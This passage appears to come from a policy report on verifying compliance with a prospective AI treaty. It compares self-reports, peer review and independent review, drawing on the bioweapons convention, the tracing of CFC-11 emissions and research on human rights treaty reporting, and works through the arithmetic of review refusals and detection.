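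All this requires money that treaty bodies often lack. The Paris committee has held its consultations with governments online because it could not pay for in-person meetings. In July 2026, it stressed that the expert reviews need sufficient funding. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026) reports that 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025 involved more than 300 experts, or about six per review.

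At that rate, an AI treaty with 50 parties and a full review of each every two years would need about 150 expert assignments a year. If five parties had frontier developers and stayed on the two-year cycle, while the other 45 had a full review every four years, the number would fall to about 83. The treaty body could use the 67 assignments saved for about 22 urgent or follow-up reviews with three experts each.

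The five governments might object to facing twice as many full reviews as everyone else. The treaty could address this by applying one published criterion to all parties, such as whether a company in the country had trained a model above a certain amount of compute. A country would then move to the faster schedule when it met the criterion, without a vote on whether it deserved more scrutiny.

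## Does independent review find more than self-reporting?

Governments have left serious breaches out of their self-reports, and outsiders have later exposed them. The evidence suggests that independent sources are better at revealing what a state is hiding. Self-reports are still useful, because studies of human rights treaties link them to better conduct. But under those treaties, independent experts read the reports and question the governments about them.

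### Yearly declarations on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined at the start but ran a very large secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation whose official work was civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

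In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year, and they began submitting declarations in 1987. The declarations did not reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme. Western governments learned much about its size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. The case shows that self-reports reveal little when a government is determined to lie, but it does not show that reviewers would have found more, since the main source was a defector.

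Each declaration now covers laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publication, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In 2024 a record 113 parties sent a declaration, about 60% of the membership. By 12 September 2025, five months after that year's deadline, 108 of the 189 parties had sent one for 2025. These figures come from *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat.

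Getting every state to submit declarations would not solve the problem. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report from the convention's meetings in Geneva, people who follow the treaty broadly agree that the declarations are not detailed enough to assess compliance. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, adds that there are doubts about the declarations' accuracy and completeness, that few people analyse them and that many are not public. The convention's support unit has four posts and a mainly administrative mandate, so no one is responsible for challenging a false declaration.

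Self-reporting still has some use for honest governments. CBW Events points out that ministries must talk to each other to fill in the forms, and may discover that they do not know about all the relevant work in their own country. An AI self-report could help in the same way if, for example, a defence ministry and an AI regulator had never compared their lists of large data centres.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to add a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group has been discussing compliance and verification again since 2023. It decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By 18 August 2026 the group had agreed on 90.6% of its draft report, but the chair had set aside some of the most divisive questions,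 including the role of consensus. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December.

### How scientists traced the CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used in cooling equipment and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required parties to end its production by 2010. Emissions should then have declined slowly as old foam and equipment released the remaining gas, but they began to rise around 2013.

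*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. It used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jumped whenever polluted air passed over. Those jumps grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia showed signs of falling regional emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The scientists found the source by using weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

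Atmospheric measurements showed that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained about 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions. The likely cause was unreported new production and use, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research. The measurements could not identify the factories or the industry responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already investigated on the ground in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, as it recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

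Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. A follow-up study using data from the same two stations, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), estimated eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, lower than the roughly 7,200 tonnes emitted each year before the increase. Publicity probably helped, although the authorities had closed some plants before the 2019 paper came out.

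Here outsiders found more than the self-reports did, and they did not need China's consent. The protocol's own committee could have gathered information in China only at the government's invitation. But the scientists were also lucky that two stations were downwind. The Conversation (2019) notes that the case exposed gaps in the global network for detecting regional emissions. Even with good data, about six years passed between the start of the increase and the paper that located it.

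An AI training run releases nothing that instruments in a neighbouring country could identify, so AI reviewers would depend much more on documents, staff and access than the atmospheric scientists did.

### Creamer and Simmons on torture and women's rights

The strongest evidence for self-reporting comes from *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), by the American political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons. They studied the UN Convention against Torture, which is separate from the European convention whose committee visits prisons. Parties to the UN treaty are supposed to report every four years. A committee of independent experts discusses each report with the government and then publishes recommendations.

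Creamer and Simmons collected data on 154 parties from 1988 to 2014. They measured conduct with an existing score that combines information on torture, killings, disappearances and similar abuses. A score of zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

A plain comparison of countries that report with countries that don't would be misleading. A government with capable institutions may be more likely both to report and to reduce torture. The two authors dealt with this in two steps:

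1. They estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, political institutions, past conduct and earlier reviews.
2. They gave more weight to countries whose review history was unlikely on that estimate, and then compared conduct two years after each review. In the simplest version of this method, a country whose actual history had a probability of 20% counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times, and one with a probability of 80% counts 1.25 times.

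After the weighting, known differences between countries should no longer predict which ones undergo review, so they should distort the comparison much less.

A single review raised the score by 0.150, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A country's history of reviews mattered more. A country that went through one additional review scored about 0.235 higher than one that did not, a result statistically significant at the 1% level. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the police and army, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution of 2004. The effect of reviews is large for a procedure that cannot punish anyone, though Creamer and Simmons call it modest.

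*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for women's rights, with reporting and review having a significant positive effect. The researchers read and scored all 621 reports that governments submitted between 1982 and 2014, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary of the research. Greater attention to the women's rights treaty did not always bring improvement. Mexican legislators referred to it more often than legislators elsewhere in the region, yet discrimination and violence persisted in Mexico.

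#### How far the studies support a causal reading

Governments choose whether to report, and those that intend to reform may be more willing to. No data set records that intention directly, so Creamer and Simmons tested how much such a hidden difference would matter. If countries that underwent review already had an unmeasured advantage of about 0.1 points on the score, the effect of an additional review would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. An advantage of that size is quite possible. However, they also found that countries with better records were not more likely to report, which makes this explanation less convincing.

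The studies also measure a whole reporting cycle rather than the self-report alone. In this cycle, a government reports, independent experts question it, and civil society groups send in their own accounts, which researchers call shadow reports. The equivalent under an AI treaty would be a third-party review that begins with a self-report. The results therefore support combining the two, but they do not show what a self-report would achieve if nobody examined it.

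Shadow reports probably contribute substantially to the effect. The torture committee typically received more than five for each state report. In 2009, for instance, a local foundation in Ecuador described ill-treatment in places of detention that did not fit the government's account, and the committee's conclusions reflected the discrepancy. The review found more than the self-report contained, much as METR learned more about Anthropic than the company disclosed in its public report.

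Creamer and Simmons looked for the effects of this process in Latin America, where they thought public pressure was most likely to work. In the 15 countries they searched, newspapers wrote more about the torture treaty in the year of a review. In Chile, the committee asked in May 2009 for a legal definition of torture that matched the treaty's, and the president sent parliament a bill by September. That bill failed, but legislators introduced another in 2014 and cited the committee's recommendations.

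The pressure is likely to be weaker in a stable autocracy, where people risk punishment for criticising the government. Democracies generally admit shortcomings in their reports, and autocracies do so much less. A later article, *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020), sets out four ways in which reporting might improve conduct: officials absorb new norms, governments learn and build capacity, citizens mobilise, and the law develops. It does not test whether each of these causes the improvement.

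This may apply only partly to AI. Lawyers and local groups often know what happened to torture victims, but perhaps only a dozen employees, all bound by confidentiality agreements, would know that a developer had skipped a safety test. Reviewers under an AI treaty could receive far fewer shadow reports than those under a human rights treaty unless the AI treaty protected such employees.

### How the methods compare

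No method is best by every criterion. The table compares the methods for a review of how a government supervises AI developers, on the assumption that third-party reviewers control their own final text.

| | Self-report | Peer review | Third-party review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for the treaty body, but a burden on officials | Moderate, since governments lend their staff | High, especially with AI specialists |
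| Speed | Quick if the government is willing | Slow if both sides must agree on the text | Several months with firm deadlines |
| Secrecy | Secrets stay with the government | Officials of a rival state may see them | Outsiders may see them |
| Expertise | Best knowledge of the country's own system | Good knowledge of how governments work | Can be chosen to fit the question |
| Candour | Poor on the government's own failures | Limited by diplomacy | High if the reviewers are secure in their posts |
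| Risk that the domestic regulator bends to its government | High, as nobody outside checks the regulator's account | Lower, but peers may be lenient | Lowest, though reviewers still need the regulator's files |

The best arguments for self-reports are that they cost little and protect secrets. A small treaty body can collect a hundred of them with a few staff, and no foreigner has to enter a laboratory. But somebody still has to read the reports, which reduces the savings. According to Creamer and Simmons, most UN members submitted the human rights reports the UN requested between 1956 and 1959, but the UN reviewed them only superficially and the exercise achieved little. In a later round, the body responsible for studying the reports generally failed to read them.

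To explain the last row of the table, suppose a minister appoints the head of the AI regulator, sets its budget and wants the country's leading developer to succeed. Even without an illegal order, the regulator's head may approve a thin assessment to avoid a quarrel. The official writing the self-report then states that the regulator assessed all 12 models released that year, and may believe it.

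Third-party reviewers could ask for a sample of the files. If three of the 12 assessments were empty and the reviewers picked four files at random, they would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one empty assessment, since the probability of missing all three is 9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9, or about 25%. If the government picked the four files, it could leave out the empty ones. Reviewers should also speak to the regulator's staff in private and ask whether ministers have cut its budget or replaced its managers after an unwelcome decision.

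A regulator under pressure could still mislead independent reviewers by filling the empty files before they arrived. Independent review reduces the risk of political interference but does not remove it. Preventing the minister from dismissing the head of the regulator is better protection.

### The self-report as a claim to test

Most systems with demanding requirements use both self-reporting and independent review. Chemical weapons inspectors start from a government's declaration of its stocks, and climate reviewers start from its emissions report. Creamer and Simmons cite research that counted 227 arms control agreements, 85 of which had no check more intrusive than self-reporting. They write that when the stakes are high, governments often add verification by an international body, inspections by other parties or outside monitoring.

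Reviewers work faster when they have a specific claim to check. If a government reports that its regulator assessed all 12 models, they can immediately ask for the evidence. Without a self-report, they would first have to find out which office supervises AI, how many models it has examined and what records it keeps. Even the CFC-11 measurements meant more because of what governments had reported. A few thousand extra tonnes would have caused little alarm if the parties had declared that they were still making the gas.

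A written claim also makes it harder for a government to change its story. If reviewers find only nine assessments, officials can't say they never promised to assess the other three models. They have to explain either a mistake or a false statement, and other parties can raise either of those more easily than a general suspicion.

The prospect of a review may also improve the reports. Creamer and Simmons describe a 2010 American law that required companies to disclose whether certain minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. Many of the first reports were nearly useless, because companies typically wrote that they could not tell. But some companies then began to trace their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as free of conflict. Reports under an AI treaty could likewise start out poor and improve, provided that reviewers told governments what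 was missing. The companies had a stronger incentive, however, because domestic regulators can usually punish firms, while treaty bodies can rarely punish states.

### What consent does to the number of breaches found

A simple calculation shows how much a right to refuse could weaken independent review. All its figures are assumptions, because nobody knows how many parties would break an AI treaty or how good the reviewers would be.

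Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and ten are in breach. When reviewers examine a party in breach, they detect the breach 70% of the time. For now, suppose they never accuse an innocent party.

- If every party must accept a review, the reviewers find 10 × 0.7 = 7 breaches.
- If parties may refuse and only 40% of the violators consent, the reviewers find 10 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8 breaches on average.

Because parties can refuse reviews, reviewers miss more than half of the breaches they would otherwise have found. Better reviewers could not make up for this, since even if they detected every breach they had a chance to examine, they would find only 10 × 0.4 = 4. A treaty body with money to spare would gain more from persuading reluctant parties to accept reviews than from hiring more skilled experts.

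Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly faulted 5% of the 90 compliant parties in a compulsory system, they would produce 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false findings alongside the seven correct ones, so almost four in ten findings would be wrong. This is a strong reason to let a government comment on the draft, even though doing so takes time.

### What a refusal reveals

The six violators that refuse review still draw some suspicion, because the other parties can see that they refused. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when fewer honest parties refuse.

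| | 5% of compliant parties refuse | 50% of compliant parties refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that refuse | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Compliant parties that refuse | 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 | 90 × 0.5 = 45 |
| All parties that refuse | 10.5 | 51 |
| Probability that a refusing party is in breach | 6 ÷ 10.5 = 57% | 6 ÷ 51 = 12% |

Before 100 parties respond to a request for review, each has a 10% chance of being in breach. If few honest parties refuse, a refusal raises that chance to 57%, which gives other governments good reason to look more closely. If half of the honest parties refuse because they fear for their secrets, a refusal raises it only to 12%. Refusing is then almost no evidence of a breach, and a violator that refuses is hard to distinguish from the 45 honest parties that also refused.

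How much a refusal changes the probability of a violation depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates. In the first case, violators refuse 12 times as often as honest parties (60% against 5%), and in the second only 1.2 times as often (60% against 50%). If both groups refused equally often, a refusal would leave the probability at 10%.

Refusing a review is evidence of cheating only where honest governments could safely accept one. Managed access protects secrets. It also makes a refusal stronger evidence, because honest governments have less reason to refuse. With AI, governments would need to be convinced of that protection, because they may fear that a single visit could expose a model's weights or a military project. Far fewer honest governments would have a reason to refuse if reviewers asked only for the regulator's budget and a list of its decisions.

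Parties also benefit from agreeing to a review when access is safe. In the first case, 85.5 compliant parties and four violators accept a review, and the reviewers miss an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 violators. A party with a clean report has a 1.2 ÷ 86.7 = 1.4% chance of being in breach. An honest government can lower suspicion from 10% to 1.4% by accepting a review, or let it rise to 57% by refusing. In the second case, a clean report still lowers suspicion to about 2.6%, but refusing raises it only two points above the original 10%, so a cautious government may refuse.

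A 57% probability that a refusing party is in breach is not proof. A treaty body that treated every refusal as a breach would misjudge 4.5 of the 10.5 parties that refuse, or more than four in ten. It would do better to treat a refusal as a reason to examine public evidence more closely.

Once refusals look suspicious, some violators may also let the reviewers in and hide the evidence. If all ten did this and the detection rate fell from 70% to 40%, the reviewers would still find four breaches, compared with 2.8 when most violators refused. They would find fewer breaches than under the right to refuse only if the detection rate fell below 28%.
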